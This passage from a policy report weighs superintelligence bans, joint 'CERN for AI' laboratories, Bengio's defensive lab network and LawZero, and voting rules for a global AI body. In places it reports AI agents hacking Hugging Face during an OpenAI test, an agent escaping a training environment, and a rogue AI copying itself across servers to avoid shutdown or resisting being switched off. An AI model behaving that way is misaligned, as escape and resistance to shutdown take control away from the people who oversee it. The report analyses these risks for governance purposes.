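To show that the idea has broad support, Miotti cites a 2025 call for prohibition signed by both Susan Rice, a national security adviser to President Obama, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. The call, which Browne also signed, asks for a ban until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence can be safe and the public consents. Miotti writes that more than 150 British and Canadian lawmakers have also supported binding limits. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that by September 2026, bills to ban superintelligent AI existed in both the United States and Britain.

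Even with a bill, a treaty is still far off. *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026) records that 22 countries declared at the UN that month that AI must stay under human control, and that the next day Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. The MIRI agreement can't take effect without the United States.

### Objections and replies

Critics of a halt most often object that it would forfeit AI's benefits. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and that refusing to build it would either deprive people of such benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers. He wants to slow progress, not stop it. Supporters of a halt reply that existing models and specialised medical systems would remain legal. These would preserve some of the benefits. As an example of what existing models can do, Landymore (2026),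 in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, mentions an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics. But patients would lose whatever more capable general models could have added, which might be a great deal if a halt lasted decades.

Definitions are another difficulty. The MIRI agreement defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, a capability no inspector could safely test. It therefore creates a legal presumption that anyone who breaks the training limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. This makes the rule enforceable, but it would also catch a developer who broke the limits for a harmless purpose. Miotti's 2023 text has a harder problem, because it also bans AI that matches people "at a wide variety of intellectual tasks". A lawyer could argue that companies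 already sell such systems.

If most countries stop, a country that cheats might gain a decisive lead. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, another supplement to the Yudkowsky and Soares book, replies that superintelligence would kill its builders too. It concedes that a reckless state might gamble if it saw a 95% chance of great power and a 5% chance of killing everyone, but argues that the real odds are far worse.

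The reply depends on what leaders believe. Suppose, as in the earlier example of two racing states, that winning is worth 4, mutual restraint 3 and disaster 0. With a 5% chance of disaster, racing is worth 0.95 × 4, or 3.8, so a state would cheat even if it fully trusted its rival to hold back. Restraint becomes the better choice only when the chance of disaster exceeds 25%. That threshold is lower if leaders think extinction is much worse than losing the race. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, at 10% or more, so most put it lower. Unless such estimates rise, a ban would need strong penalties as well as warnings.

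Many people doubt the danger itself. The TIME essay reports that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, compared worrying about extinction to "worrying about turbojet safety in 1920". The essay answers that a single breakthrough could bring human-level AI within months, too fast for governments to write rules afterwards. The comparison also fits less well now, because nobody could inspect a turbojet in 1920, while AI systems can already be tested. In the summer of 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI test hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Aguirre notes that a UN scientific panel then warned that existing safeguards were "unravelling". The incident is evidence that developers can lose control of systems during tests, but it is much weaker evidence that a superintelligent system would kill everyone.

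Amodei (2026) objects in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He argues that the risk depends on how carefully developers train, examine and restrain their models, so governments should concentrate on how companies build AI. MIRI researchers would answer that nobody yet knows how much care superintelligence would require. A slower pace is a compromise between these positions. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a plan to spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a single year, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

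A halt could also help authoritarian governments, since it would bring AI hardware under central control and require officials to track researchers. Scher and colleagues accept this risk but think the alternative is worse. They expect that, without a halt, between one and ten people might control the first superintelligence.

### The limits that OpenAI proposed

On 30 November 2026, the day of Amodei's second essay, Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want AI companies to agree on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. These limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved, but a company would have to show enough safeguards before passing each threshold. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that they would rather never build superintelligence than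 give up human control over the future. They add that OpenAI paused work on its strongest models in September because an AI agent had broken out of a closed training environment.

They suggest measuring capability by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 8 means that the model's predictions of the next piece of text are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely options, so a lower score is better. Like any limit based on capability, a perplexity limit could not apply before training starts. Perplexity also does not measure how far a model exceeds people at planning or persuasion, so somebody would have to decide which score is too low to allow.

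OpenAI's essay leaves that decision to society. As Constantin notes, it does not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. In 2023 Altman and Brockman wanted an international authority that could inspect companies and restrict their models. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, dismisses the new proposal as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That fairly describes its enforcement, but its principle goes further than Downes allows. Altman and Brockman warn that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were far beyond human understanding. If they are right, solving alignment, the main condition for ending MIRI's halt, would not be enough to make superintelligence safe to build.

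## Should governments build the most advanced AI together in one laboratory?

Under MIRI's plan, a halt might end with a globally monitored project that continued development cautiously. Other researchers want governments to set up a joint project much sooner, and they usually call it a "CERN for AI". After the Second World War, Niels Bohr and other leading physicists lobbied European governments for a shared laboratory. The governments established CERN in 1954 under the auspices of UNESCO, the UN's science and culture agency, as Chatham House recounts. CERN now has 24 member countries and researchers of more than 100 nationalities, according to *Frontier AI initiative* by the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels.

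CERN appeals to people in AI as a model because its members share machines that few of them could afford alone. But its research on particles has little immediate commercial or military value, so it can publish its results. It also has no monopoly, since it decides who uses its Large Hadron Collider but can't stop anyone else from building a collider.

CERN has its own AI project, separate from proposals for governments to build advanced AI in one laboratory. Constantin (2026), in *CERN and Mistral plan an AI foundation model for particle physics*, reports that CERN will work with the French company Mistral on a model trained on billions of simulated particle collisions.

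### Three designs with one name

A shared safety research centre, such as Ho and colleagues' AI Safety Project, would study how to make AI safe while companies went on building it. The centre could publish much of what it learned.

A pooled computing facility would buy chips for researchers who can't afford enough of them. Private laboratories would keep operating and might rent time on it.

In an exclusive project, member governments would build the most powerful AI systems together in one laboratory and ban everyone else from building them. Supporters want this to end the race between developers. Enforcing the ban would require the same chip tracking and inspections as a ban that made no exception for the laboratory.

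### Europe's pooled laboratory

On 2 December 2026, the European Commission, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI). It combines public computing with private investment, according to the Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports initial funding of more than €1 billion and an expected start in the second quarter of 2027. Private partners have promised €800 million over five years, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026).

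Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026) puts the laboratory's computing at 100 million chip-hours a year, equivalent to about 11,400 chips running continuously. If each chip worked at the rate assumed earlier for an H100, they would do about 1.4 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP a year, or 140 times the level at which MIRI would ban a training run. That is a lot of computing for research, though several projects would presumably share it.

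EFAI's initial funding is still far less than supporters of a European CERN for AI requested. CFG's *Building CERN for AI*, a blueprint from early 2025, estimated the cost at €30–35 billion over the first three years, about 30 times as much. CFG noted that OpenAI was already building clusters of more than 100,000 advanced chips.

CFG's laboratory would begin with the EU, its close neighbours and trusted partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Other countries might join later at a lower tier, with less access to sensitive technology. Outside researchers would run open projects, and permanent staff would do the work that needed tight security. Companies could help pay for research and license the results, and they could still build frontier AI themselves.

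The EU is also pooling money for computing sites that it calls AI gigafactories. In July 2026 it invited bids to build up to seven, with the support of 18 member states and a target of more than €30 billion in total investment (Loupia, 2026, *IA : Bruxelles débloque 5 milliards d’euros pour rattraper Washington et Pékin*). Each site would have more than 100,000 advanced processors, according to The Good Lobby, which expects decisions on the bids in early 2027.

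The European Commission's *Turning strategy into action* (2026) describes a separate EU competition that will fund a single project to train a frontier model. According to Cineca's *AI-BOOST together with EuroHPC launches “Frontier AI grand challenge”*, a private company must lead the project, the model must have at least 400 billion parameters (individual weights), and the winner must publish these weights. Publication is the easiest way to share the benefits, but it rules out the secrecy that an exclusive laboratory would need.

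European leaders mostly want these projects to make Europe more competitive. CFG's *CERN for AI* quotes Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, as wanting Europe to become "a global leader in AI innovation" by pooling resources as CERN does. At the Paris summit where EFAI began, French president Emmanuel Macron said "we can win this race", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race*. CFG argues that a non-profit laboratory would be free of the commercial pressure to "release or perish", which may be true, but governments that want to win a race can also apply pressure.

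### The Island, MAGIC and Hassabis's final steps

In a *Financial Times* essay in April 2023, Ian Hogarth, an investor in AI companies, argued for slowing the AI race and described an idea for an exclusive laboratory he called "the Island" (summarised in Longreads' *We must slow down the race to God-like AI*, 2023). That October, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis designed a similar institution for artificial general intelligence (AGI) in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023). A more recent plan from Forethought, a research group in Oxford, is modelled on Intelsat, which countries founded in 1964 to build and own a global satellite network (*What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, 2026).

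| Plan | Members | Security | Private laboratories | Benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Island | Governments, as at CERN | A site cut off from outside networks | May not try to build "God-like" AI | Companies could sell systems proved safe |
| MAGIC | Open to all countries, perhaps led by the US and China | An isolated site with vetted staff | May not train models above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Shared among members |
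| Intelsat for AGI | The US and eight allies, then others | Encrypted weights, split among the founders | May do frontier training only under contract to the project | Part-ownership, including for cooperative non-members |

Hogarth's Island was a thought experiment, with no budget or list of members. Hogarth cited CERN as a precedent for taking the profit motive out of potentially dangerous research. A system could leave the Island only after it was proven safe. Nobody can yet prove that a very capable AI is safe, so the Island might never release anything.

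MAGIC's staff would first try to roughly match the ability of GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in 2023, using designs that people could understand and whose limits they could prove. If they succeeded, they would build something slightly more capable; otherwise, they would stop and wait for a breakthrough.

Meanwhile, member states would make cloud-computing companies block any larger training run, and would keep a directory of advanced chips. They would also withhold chips, chip designs and manufacturing equipment from countries that did not join or broke the rules.

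Each researcher in the laboratory would know only part of the work. Staff would accept monitoring of their private lives, face prison for leaking secrets and agree not to work on similar projects after leaving. *Taking control* (2023), which presents the same plan, adds regular tests of the site's defences. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest Singapore as a location because it has good relations with both the United States and China. Every country could join the ban and share the results, but only vetted experts would see the most sensitive research.

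The first benefits would be scientific advances, such as successors to AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. Sharing a discovery with another country costs almost nothing. Profits from general-purpose AI would be harder to divide, and the plan has no formula for doing so.

MAGIC has also become less attractive since 2023, because many models above its limit are now public. A laboratory that started again at the level of GPT-4 might spend years offering its members general-purpose models less capable than those they could download for free, though its narrow scientific systems might still be worth having.

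Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, wants an international equivalent of CERN for the final steps to AGI. Stellar Moments, summarising his interview with Bloomberg, reports that he would include philosophers, social scientists and economists in it as well as engineers. According to the blog New Savanna (2026), he thinks a pause by one company, one country or even the whole West would achieve nothing without worldwide agreement on at least minimum standards.

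These remarks leave open how the institution would guard its work, what would happen to models companies had already built, and who would share the benefits. Somebody would also have to recognise the final steps before a company took them. Hassabis told Fortune (2026) that international cooperation on safety was "very hard with geopolitics as it is today". In the meantime, he would rely on cooperation among the heads of the leading laboratories.

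### A project modelled on Intelsat

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) argues that CERN and the Manhattan Project are poor models because people will probably use AGI mainly for commercial purposes. Intelsat shows that countries can build a commercially and strategically important technology together.

Forethought's 2026 plan defines AGI as AI that does essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, together with the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are important to chip production. Taiwan would not be a founder, because its presence might deter China from joining later.

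The United States would own 52% of the project and the other founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries that stopped training frontier models, half split equally and half by population. Companies and other countries could buy the remaining 23%, but companies would have no vote. The nine founders, with less than a tenth of the world's people, would own about two-thirds of the project. Forethought calls this unjust but suspects that the United States would not accept a more equal split.

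The US would have 52% of the votes, so it could decide ordinary matters alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of at least six founders, so the US would have to persuade five of its eight partners. These decisions include which goals and values to train into the AI, whether to release its weights and whether to deploy it. Starting a larger training run is not among the examples of major decisions, so the US could apparently order one by itself.

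Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind would build the AI under contract. The project would pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than the companies would otherwise attempt, and would eventually build superintelligence. Half the data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country could shut down any data centre. No one could decrypt the weights unless six founders consented.

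Cooperative non-members would get cheap but restricted access to the AI and a promise that members would not use it to violate their sovereignty. Non-members that did not cooperate would lose all AI-related trade. Forethought presents the plan as unfinished and expects many of its details to be wrong.

### Would one laboratory end the race?

If rivals build AI together, neither gains by cutting corners to finish first. Each could still start a secret project, so they would still need inspectors, but a joint laboratory would give them something to lose by cheating. In the earlier example, where winning the race was worth 4 and mutual restraint 3, a state would cheat even if it trusted its rival to hold back. If its share of the laboratory's benefits were worth more than 1, and cheats forfeited their share, restraint would become the better choice, so a laboratory could partly replace other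 penalties for cheating.

A joint laboratory would end the race to build advanced AI only if the main rivals joined it. The MAGIC proposal calls for both the United States and China to join but doesn't explain how to persuade them. Forethought leaves China out of the founding group because it assumes that Washington would refuse to include it, and concedes that this could lead to a race or a conflict. The project's larger training runs would also bring AGI sooner. Forethought accepts this because the project would gain a bigger lead, which would let it slow down at dangerous moments, and thinks that even a pause of a few months could be very valuable. The project would end the race among Western companies but might speed up the one with China.

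### A single point of failure

Building the most advanced AI in one laboratory reduces some risks and increases others. Suppose that each of five companies has an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98<sup>5</sup>, or about 10%. A single laboratory would be safer than the five together even if it were four times as dangerous as any one of them, with an 8% chance of causing a catastrophe.

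Now suppose that researchers must discover a way to control superintelligence, and that each laboratory has a 30% chance of finding it. The chance that at least one succeeds would be 83% with five laboratories, compared with 30% with one. Real laboratories use similar methods and learn from each other, so both differences would be smaller in practice.

These examples suggest having many teams for safety research but few for building the most capable systems. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that a variety of research groups would probably make faster progress on safety, and they would consider a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, an idea they take partly from Bengio. Some versions of their project would also lend computing power to outsiders. SPRIND, Germany's innovation agency, goes much further in *What if the next frontier lab was yours to build?*, which offers up to €25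 million each to as many as ten competing teams. That increases the chance of finding something new, but also the number of developers who could make a dangerous mistake.

### Theft and concentrated power

An exclusive laboratory would be the most valuable target in the world for spies. Hausenloy and colleagues reply that well-funded projects can keep secrets, citing the Manhattan Project, which employed about 130,000 people at its peak. But Soviet spies infiltrated that project, which weakens the example. Hausenloy and colleagues also admit that the safety research they propose could be dangerous if it leaked. For example, a method for getting more ability out of small, controlled models might make the largest existing models much more powerful.

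A better reply is that thieves can already target the least careful of several companies, and that governments could guard a single site more heavily than companies guard theirs. Forethought's proposal to split the weights would protect stored copies. But computers need the weights in usable form to run a model, and the security features of today's chips cannot protect a frontier model while it runs.

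Whether one laboratory would concentrate power depends on the alternative. Forethought thinks its plan would make an AI-enabled dictatorship less likely than a purely American government project would, because allies would insist on checks. But the plan would put more power in fewer hands than regulated private companies would. The shutdown switches are meant to stop the United States from seizing the project once AGI exists. A determined American government could try to disable the switches on its own soil, and its partners would have to notice in time.

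### Reluctant companies and the cost

Leading companies would probably fight MAGIC because they would lose the part of their business that attracts the most investment. Forethought proposes giving them contracts and part-ownership instead. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Brundage also favours merging existing frontier efforts into a single secure and transparent project. Generous terms might win over the companies, but Altman has warned against such centralisation. If persuasion failed, governments could compel the companies by law.

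Most leading AI companies are American, so the United States would have to agree to a joint laboratory. Trump rejected international schemes to govern AI in September 2026. Forethought suggests that allies could press the United States to agree by threatening to withhold the machines that make advanced chips, or to close their markets to American AI. It expects such threats to become credible only if governments believe AGI is close.

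Estimates of the cost vary widely. CFG expects that from 2027 only organisations with billion-dollar budgets will be able to train frontier models, and that development costs will rise 3.5 times a year. On that trend, if a frontier model cost $1 billion in 2027, one in 2030 would cost about $43 billion. Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, over 20 times as much, and doubts that governments would easily agree to spend it.

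An exclusive laboratory would not have to match private spending if its members enforced the ban, because nobody else could legally train a larger model. Europe's laboratory has no such protection, and its initial funding might not pay for one frontier model in 2028, even at CFG's lower cost estimate. EFAI's founders plan to study new kinds of AI, such as models of the physical world, and CFG argues that DeepSeek's success with relatively few resources shows that the biggest spender does not always win. The laboratory therefore has a reasonable chance of making useful discoveries, but it could not control how fast American and Chinese companies moved.

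## What is a humanity defence organisation?

In October 2023 Yoshua Bengio proposed a humanity defence organisation for cases in which measures such as inspections and a joint laboratory fail. Inspectors can miss a secret training run, and a joint laboratory cannot control what its rivals build. The name comes from the headline of his interview in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, *'AI Godfather' Yoshua Bengio: We need a humanity defense organization*.

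Bengio feared that AI would develop faster than governments could regulate it and would threaten democracy and national security, according to The Decoder's *Yoshua Bengio fears catastrophic AI risks, calls for 'defense of humanity' organization*. He also warned that a few companies could use AI to dominate the economy and perhaps politics. He said regulation could make catastrophes less likely, limit their size, or "push back the time when something really bad is going to happen".

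The organisation was only a sketch. The Decoder's account mentions no members, budget, legal powers or method of defence. Bengio's *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023), published the previous month in the *Journal of Democracy*, contains much more of the design. It proposes laboratories whose single mission is to defend humanity safely against "rogue AIs", though it does not use the interview's phrase.

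### A network of laboratories

Bengio calls a powerful AI rogue if it pursues harmful goals, whether or not anyone intended them. The term covers a terrorist's tool as well as a system that has escaped its developer's control. He imagines such an AI attacking with millions of computer viruses, coordinated more closely than any human team could manage, and using large numbers of social media accounts to study and persuade people individually. He argues that people could not cope with such an attacker alone, so they would need AI that also surpasses human intelligence. The laboratories would have to work out how to build it and keep it safe.

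Each laboratory would be an independent non-profit, and a group of democracies would provide most of the money. An umbrella organisation would coordinate the laboratories, set their safety standards and governance rules, and perhaps pool their computing power and part of their funds. It would also work with a global institution such as the UN, so that poorer countries had a say and non-members could adopt some of the same safety standards. The laboratories would develop defences, and the members' security agencies would help deploy them.

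Bengio calls for strong governance with an international and democratic mandate in *Proposal for a Multilateral Network of Public Good AI Research Labs*, a short summary on his website. He does not say how many laboratories there should be, what they would cost or how their members would vote. Unlike an exclusive joint laboratory, the plan does not require private developers to stop.

### Why several laboratories, and why independent ones

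Bengio wanted several laboratories because any one of them could fail. If one lost control of its AI, the others could use similarly capable systems against it. They would also act as a counterweight if democracy collapsed in one of the host countries. Several teams trying different approaches and sharing their results should make faster progress than one. Governments would have to cooperate on defences anyway because computer viruses cross borders.

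More laboratories also make an accident more likely. In the earlier example, the chance is about 10% with five laboratories, compared with 2% with one. If nobody could stop a rogue AI from a lone laboratory, the network would be safer only if its other members could stop a rogue AI from one of the laboratories about four times in five. They might all fail if they had copied the same flawed method from each other, and the sharing that speeds up their research makes this more likely.

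Companies could raise money faster, but Bengio expects their investors to demand growth and discourage them from sharing discoveries. Companies might also reject a safer design, such as an AI that cannot act on its own, because it would have far fewer commercial uses. Governments might use the laboratories' AI against other countries or against political opponents at home. Bengio therefore proposes that democracies negotiate the funding together and forbid the laboratories from using AI for military or economic dominance.

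A laboratory may not stay non-profit once computing becomes expensive. PYMNTS's *AI Pioneer Yoshua Bengio Launches Nonprofit to Develop Safe AI* reports that OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit counterweight to Google, then created a profit-making subsidiary because it could not otherwise raise the billions it needed. Public money would relieve that pressure, but a laboratory that depends on government grants is not fully independent of governments. Funding from several countries would help, provided no single country could close a laboratory by withdrawing.

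The laboratories would share their work with each other but keep much of it from everyone else, because attackers who knew the defences could design around them and a rogue AI could read anything on the internet. Bengio would also keep secret any discovery that made AI more capable. However, the laboratories would share safe applications, such as medical ones, with universities and companies, and would probably offer some safety methods to every country.

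### How defence differs from regulation

Regulators try to prevent anyone from building or releasing a dangerous system, while defenders assume somebody eventually will. Bengio expects this because some countries will have weak rules, companies and armies may neglect safety when they compete, and terrorists will ignore the law. Governments may also regulate too late, or choose the wrong tests because researchers do not yet know how best to measure catastrophic risks.

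A defence that worked would protect people regardless of who had built the attacking system or why. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that stopping a superintelligence when it tried to do harm would protect against a hostile state or company that used an obedient AI to seize power, as well as against AI with the wrong goals. It adds that the release of model weights would no longer threaten human survival. No treaty described in the earlier sections could provide all of these protections.

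Even a good defence would probably fail eventually against repeated attacks. Defenders who defeat nine attacks in ten have only about a 35% chance of defeating ten in a row. If regulation prevented nine of those ten attacks, they would have a 90% chance of defeating the remaining one. Defence therefore needs regulation to keep the number of attacks small. Bengio called his network a "Plan B" and wanted governments to invest in regulation and safety research as well.

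In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) apply similar reasoning to one country. They advise the United States to make itself more resilient whatever course AI takes, without trying to win or slow the AI race. Their plan includes countering rivals' AI-enabled military forces. A single government could start on it immediately, but rivals would have more reason to fear the plan than a network that they believed had renounced military advantage.

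### A dangerous model from outside the treaty

Suppose a company in a country that has joined no AI treaty trains a model that is exceptionally good at breaking into computers, and publishes the weights. Someone then instructs copies of it to attack banks and power companies and to install themselves on any suitable machine they can enter.

| Stage | What an inspectorate could do | What a defence organisation could do |
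|---|---|---|
| Before the release | Notice a large data centre or unusual chip purchases and warn its members, but not enter the site | Find and help repair flaws in widely used software |
| After the release | Estimate the size of the training run and identify the likely developer | Download the model, study its methods on isolated computers and warn likely victims |
| During the attack | Use chip records to help find data centres running copies | Distribute repairs and tools for detecting the model, and advise which machines to disconnect |
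| Afterwards | Give governments evidence for sanctions | Help restore systems and prepare for modified versions |

The inspectorate would be most useful if its warning led members to cut off the company's chips before it finished training the model. After the release, the defenders would do most of the work. Publication would give them one advantage, because they could study the same model the attackers were using. If the company had kept the model secret and carried out the attack itself, the defenders would have only the traces left on victims' machines to study.

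Vox explains that a hostile AI trying to avoid shutdown would quickly copy itself to every server it could reach. Its size would limit where it could run. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a one-terabyte model would need at least 13 of them, though compressed versions would need fewer. Even so, cloud companies that watched for the model could deny it many of the best machines.

Governments would also need to know who or what was attacking them. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants advised the US president during a global cyberattack. About a week into the game, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and were still spreading, with no known motive. RAND reports that identifying who or what was responsible was a key need, because it would shape the international response. A government that mistook such an attack for a rival's might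 retaliate against the wrong country. An organisation with staff from many countries could help prevent that, since rivals might trust its findings more than each other's.

If these measures failed, governments would have only desperate ones left. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, examined electromagnetic pulses set off high above the Earth, a shutdown of the global internet, and specialised "tool AI" that would fight the rogue system. None is reliable and all could do enormous damage, according to a summary in Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI* (2025). The tool AI most resembles Bengio's idea, which is a reason not to expect much from Bengio's idea in an emergency. However, Vermeer was considering measures that a government could take alone and at short notice, while Bengio's laboratories would prepare for years with other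 governments' help.

The defenders could do less if the model helped somebody make a pathogen. Bengio includes biological weapons among his reasons for defensive AI, and such AI might speed up the design of a vaccine, but factories would still have to make it and health services deliver it. To prepare for this danger, a humanity defence organisation would need doctors, stockpiles and disease monitoring as well as AI laboratories.

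### Could the defenders become the danger?

Bengio accepts that a defensive AI could itself go rogue. Nobody in 2023 knew how to guarantee that an AI would not acquire unwanted goals, and one that came to value its own survival might resist being switched off. The laboratories would also be building knowledge of attack methods into their systems, since it would be hard to defend against those methods without it. He proposes doing the safety research alongside the defensive work and having several laboratories that could restrain each other's systems.

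This would not satisfy people who want to halt AI development. A defensive AI that could beat the strongest attackers would probably take far more than 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train, which the MIRI agreement would ban. The agreement's supporters could say that the network would build what it was meant to protect people from. Bengio could reply that a halt needs a plan for the country that ignores it. However, MIRI's plan is to disrupt the offending project, which does not require a more capable AI. The case for the network is therefore stronger if a halt is politically impossible.

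### Could the defenders keep up?

An attacker may need to find only one flaw, while defenders have to find many and persuade the owners of old equipment to install the repairs. But in software, defenders can search a program for flaws before its release, and one repair can protect everyone who installs it. They may also have more computing power than a criminal group. These advantages are much smaller in biology, where nobody can protect people against a new disease overnight.

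Bengio also assumed that most rogue AIs would come from the latest published research, which would put the network's laboratories ahead if they had unpublished discoveries. That assumption now looks doubtful, because the agents that hacked Hugging Face in 2026 came from a test at OpenAI, one of the developers that a publicly funded network would find hardest to outspend. If the most dangerous systems escape from the leading companies, the defenders may be less capable than the attackers from the start. Governments could reduce the gap by requiring companies to let the network's laboratories study new models before release, but the network is supposed to guard against the failure of that kind of regulation.

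### Secrecy and democratic control

Bengio wants democratic control of research that citizens could not see. Parliaments have a similar problem with intelligence agencies, and some handle it through small committees whose members may read secret files. The laboratories could also inspect each other, though they might be reluctant to do so if they depend on each other's discoveries. Neither method lets the public judge the work directly.

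It would help if defensive laboratories published more about their failures than about their methods. BetaKit's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Bengio and more than 400 other members of the scientific community signed an open letter calling for an international body to set standards for containing AI and keep a record of containment failures. Developers would report every such failure to the body, and the reports would eventually become public. A defensive laboratory could follow the same rule and disclose that its AI had escaped without explaining how its defences worked.

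Countries outside the network would be harder to reassure. Bengio would build it among democracies because he thinks authoritarian leaders, who face few checks, are more likely to make overconfident decisions about AI and to put their own power first. That would exclude China, whose officials would see a group of mostly Western countries secretly developing AI more capable than anything public, and would have to trust its promise not to seek dominance. China might respond with a similar programme. The laboratories could invite foreign inspectors to check how they used their chips, but inspectors cannot yet tell from such checks what an AI is for.

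### From the network to LawZero

No government has created Bengio's network. In June 2025 he instead founded a single laboratory, LawZero, in Montreal. It launched with more than 15 researchers, as a non-profit to protect it from market and government pressure (LawZero, 2025), both of which Bengio had worried about in 2023. Its donors, who included Skype founding engineer Jaan Tallinn and the Future of Life Institute, gave $30 million, which Bengio expected to pay for about 18 months of basic research, according to The Next Web's *The most-cited computer scientist alive says AI could make humanity extinct*.

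In response to the objection that defensive AI may turn on its makers, LawZero is developing what it calls Scientist AI, which would predict and explain things but have no goals of its own. In July 2026 the laboratory published a mathematical framework for arguing that such a system would be safe, and announced it in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026). The argument will hold in practice only if the AI that engineers eventually train matches the mathematical description.

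Scientist AI would first serve as a guardrail for other companies' AI agents. It would estimate the chance that an agent's next action would cause harm, and block the action if the chance was too high. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check*, from November 2026, says that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

Somebody will have to choose the threshold, and even a low one can allow a high total risk. Suppose a guardrail allows any action with less than a one-in-a-million chance of disaster. If an agent took a million actions just under that limit, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 63%. A guardrail also works only on systems whose operators install it. The company in the example above would have no reason to install one, and anyone who downloaded its model could remove the guardrail. Scientist AI may make accidents rarer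 among careful developers, but defending against careless or hostile ones would require other tools too.

LawZero has since become more like one of the laboratories in the 2023 paper. In September 2026 Canada and Germany promised it up to C$300 million (LawZero, 2026). It will use the money to open an office in Berlin and secure its own computing in Canada, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026). Even the full amount is far below the billion-dollar budgets that CFG expects frontier training to require from 2027. A guardrail may need less computing than the systems it supervises, but an AI meant to outthink them would probably need at least as much.

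LawZero's governance is also simpler than the structure Bengio designed in 2023. In January 2026, it appointed a six-member board that includes Bengio, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment. Stefan Löfven, a former Swedish prime minister, joined a separate advisory council. The members of these bodies do not represent a group of democracies, and no umbrella organisation sets rules for LawZero and similar laboratories.

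### What Bengio has asked governments to do since

In November 2025 Bengio returned to the idea of countries working together in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, which he co-wrote. It proposes a partnership of "bridge powers" and cites CERN and the aircraft maker Airbus as precedents. According to Aventine, the paper argues that a coalition of middle powers could build its own frontier models. Members would pool computing, data and skilled people to protect their sovereignty, economic competitiveness and security, according to the Paris Peace Forum (2025).

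Those aims would probably attract more governments than defence against rogue AI. But in 2023 Bengio warned that national economic interests could start an arms race and push safety aside. A partnership that helped its members compete might also pay for defensive research, though ministers would find that research easier to cut than a product that earned money.

In *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, given on 23 September 2026, Bengio called for much stronger regulation, including licences for frontier AI, compulsory liability insurance and a shared system for reporting incidents. Developers would have to show independent experts that a system was safe before training it and again before deploying it. He also wanted international agreements to guarantee that AI was safe by design, but he did not mention a defensive network.

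The request for licences is a change of emphasis, because in 2023 he had warned that licensing could leave a few laboratories with dangerous amounts of power. That was one of his reasons for wanting well-governed public laboratories. The speech and the October letter concentrate on preventing accidents and learning from them. If an AI escaped today, the company that built it and the affected governments would still have to organise the response themselves.

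## Who would control a global AI body, and how could it enforce its decisions?

An international AI body would need voting rules and a way to respond when members don't comply. Governments have tried most of the possible arrangements in other fields. Powerful states have been most willing to be outvoted when the result did not bind them, as in the UN General Assembly.

### Who could block a decision

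Requiring more votes for a decision makes it harder to reach, but means that fewer members can be overruled. *lit review of some international organisations*, an informal survey whose author relied partly on language models, describes this trade-off in bodies such as the International Monetary Fund (IMF). The table adds two proposals for AI, Forethought's project modelled on Intelsat and the organisation in *Proposal for an International AI Governance Organisation to Prevent Catastrophic AI Outcomes* (Bayer, 2025).

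| Arrangement | Example | Who could block a decision |
|---|---|---|
| One vote per state | UN General Assembly | Half of the members voting, but no state alone |
| Reserved seats for the most capable states | IAEA board | On most questions, half of the board members voting, but no state alone |
| Vetoes for major powers | UN Security Council | Any of the five permanent members, or any seven of the 15 members |
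| Votes in proportion to economic weight | IMF | The United States alone, on changes that need 85% of the votes |
| A small founding coalition | Forethought's project | On major decisions, the United States alone or any four of the nine founders |
| Seats for companies, researchers and civil society | Bayer's organisation | States, but only on founding standards |

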